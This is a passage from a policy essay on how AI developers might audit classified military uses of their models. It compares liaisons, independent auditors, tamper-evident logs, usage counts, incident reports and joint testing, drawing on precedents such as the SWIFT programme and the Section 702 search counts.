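On 8 December the House had a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually means negotiators from both chambers have settled the wording. It was still a bill that day, so none of the June proposals had become law. Negotiators often weaken or drop a committee's proposals.

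Congress has done very little on contract terms. After a House committee rejected the amendment against blacklisting in March, lawmakers worked mainly on provisions to promote competition among AI suppliers. None of the proposals, as publicly described, would give developers access to records of use or settle whether a contract may set limits that go beyond the law.

### Checks that need not reveal an operation

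A developer could get some assurance from an audit without learning about any operation. The June memorandum's rule against vendors blocking or altering a system doesn't forbid anyone to check records afterwards.

A developer might still hesitate to ask, because the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to cover companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower, since it requires a repeated "pattern of conduct", but few companies will want to risk their contracts on that difference.

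| Design | Who would see what | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared company liaisons | A few of the developer's staff see prompts from the projects they work on | Misuse and failures in those projects |
| Cleared independent auditor | An outsider reads logs and mission records; the developer gets only a conclusion | Breaches that depend on purpose or on what happened after the answer |
| Logs kept on the government network | The government holds the records; the developer sees none | Anything recorded, if an inspector later looks |
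| Counts or yes-or-no reports | The developer sees a number or a signed answer | Large changes in use |
| Declassified incident reports | The developer reads a description with the secrets removed | Failures and accidents, rarely deliberate misuse |
| Joint testing before deployment | Both sides see invented tasks and the model's answers | Faults and unexpected refusals |

OpenAI says it has staff with security clearances working as liaisons. It hasn't said whether they have found anything, and might not be allowed to. Even without bad faith, the department can make this check ineffective by assigning the liaisons to logistics while another team does the surveillance.

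A liaison who finds a breach also needs somewhere to take it besides the whistleblower channels. Congress gave phone and internet companies that receive secret surveillance orders a right to challenge them in court, but a developer that sells a model has no equivalent right. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey a secret order to hand over users' messages and fought it before the surveillance court. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost, but a cleared judge heard its objection.

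**An independent auditor** could check classified uses, and the best precedent comes from banking. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. By 2003 SWIFT's executives were thinking of pulling out, and American officials agreed to stronger controls to keep them in. Analysts had to link each search to a terrorism investigation. SWIFT's representatives sat with the analysts and could block a search, and an outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the searches. A 2010 agreement between the US and the European Union let the European Commission appoint an overseer.

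So the US government has let a private company watch secret intelligence work, and even stop it, when the government badly needed what the company had. The controls also caught an improper search, and a Treasury official said in 2006 that one person had been removed from the programme over it. The requirement to record a reason seems especially useful for AI, since prompts often don't include one.

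The comparison with SWIFT is limited because SWIFT's data had one permitted purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands, and nobody was using the payment records in combat. Civil liberties groups also doubted that Booz Allen, which earned much of its income from the government, was independent. The same doubt would apply to most organisations with enough cleared staff to audit a military AI system. Giving an auditor the power to block searches would now conflict with the June memorandum, but letting an auditor only read and report would not.

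An auditor who reads a random sample of prompts can miss rare breaches. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 prompts at random from a million. If 1,000 of the million break the contract, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 10 do, the chance is about 3%. An auditor looking for rare breaches would do better to start with the units that have access to purchased data. There is no public sign that anyone has tried an independent audit of a language model on a classified military network.

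**Logs on the government's network** are one way to check classified uses, and Claude Gov's risk scores are an existing, limited example. Wei and Shu propose a state-owned log to protect the military from its supplier. A developer worries instead that the government may alter the log, or that the log may disappear before an inspector arrives, as the software copies did in the 4DD case.

Cryptography can help detect changes to the log. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically recover the text from it. The network's operator could send the developer a fingerprint of the log each month. If an inspector later calculated a different fingerprint from the stored log, somebody must have changed the log. Public logs of website security certificates work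 on a similar principle, though no military is known to do this with AI records. The method can't reveal a prompt that nobody logged.

**Counts and yes-or-no reports.** American intelligence agencies publish some counts about secret programmes. In 2022 they disclosed that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data in 2021. The FBI tightened its rules, and the reported figure for 2024 was about 5,500. The count had helped to expose a problem without revealing operational detail. But whoever defines what is counted can make the number smaller. In 2024 Justice Department reviewers found that a filter in one FBI system was running searches that agents hadn't been recording as searches.

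An even closer example is a January 2021 memo, cited by the ACLU and CDT, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it had allowed searches of Americans' purchased phone-location data five times in two and a half years. Larkspur, the invented developer whose licence bars such searches, would need only one such figure, and the memo suggests that the government can release it.

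Yes-or-no answers are easier to give, but they are also more likely to be wrong. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was untrue but couldn't say so in public because the facts were classified. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

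**Incident reports.** After a serious crash, the Air Force normally produces a safety report, kept confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, and a separate accident report that it can publish. A Pentagon advisory board also published an unclassified summary of what went wrong when automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, but it took almost two years. An AI developer would want to hear much sooner, since by then it would have replaced the model several times.

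Units can defeat this design by not reporting, or by classifying everything. The design also depends on someone recognising a failure, so an analyst who believes a wrong answer will not report it.

**Joint testing.** Starting in 2024, experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. They gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it was allowed to have, but not the secrets behind them. Anthropic then used invented conversations to build a filter, which was about 96% accurate in early tests.

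The Pentagon could test military tasks in the same way, and the June memorandum calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range. Joint testing would reassure the military about hidden refusals at least as much as it would reassure the developer. But it wouldn't show how the model is used after delivery. The military could connect the model to new tools right away, and a model that passed every test could still perform a task the contract forbids.

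If a developer could get only one of these, the best choice would be an independent auditor, who could ask why an analyst ran a search and whether an officer approved a strike. Counts and log fingerprints are much cheaper and would make the auditor harder to fool. The Pentagon would have to agree to any of them, and it has less reason to agree now that it has several suppliers.

### The working group OpenAI announced

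On 2 March OpenAI wrote that the department planned to set up a working group of leaders from the main AI laboratories, the cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Nine months later, there is no public sign that the group has met, though it may be meeting privately. No membership list or agenda appears to be public. OpenAI described the group as a place for dialogue and did not say it would have access to logs or the power to investigate complaints. A standing group could still negotiate a common audit design, so that no company has to ask for one alone and risk seeming difficult to work with.

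### The European Union's exemption

European law leaves much the same gap. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A developer that sells a general-purpose model commercially in Europe still has duties under the Act, such as documenting the model. But if an army installs that model in a system used only for defence, the Act gives neither the developer nor a civilian regulator a right to see what the army does with it. Any such right would have to come from national law or the developer's contract.
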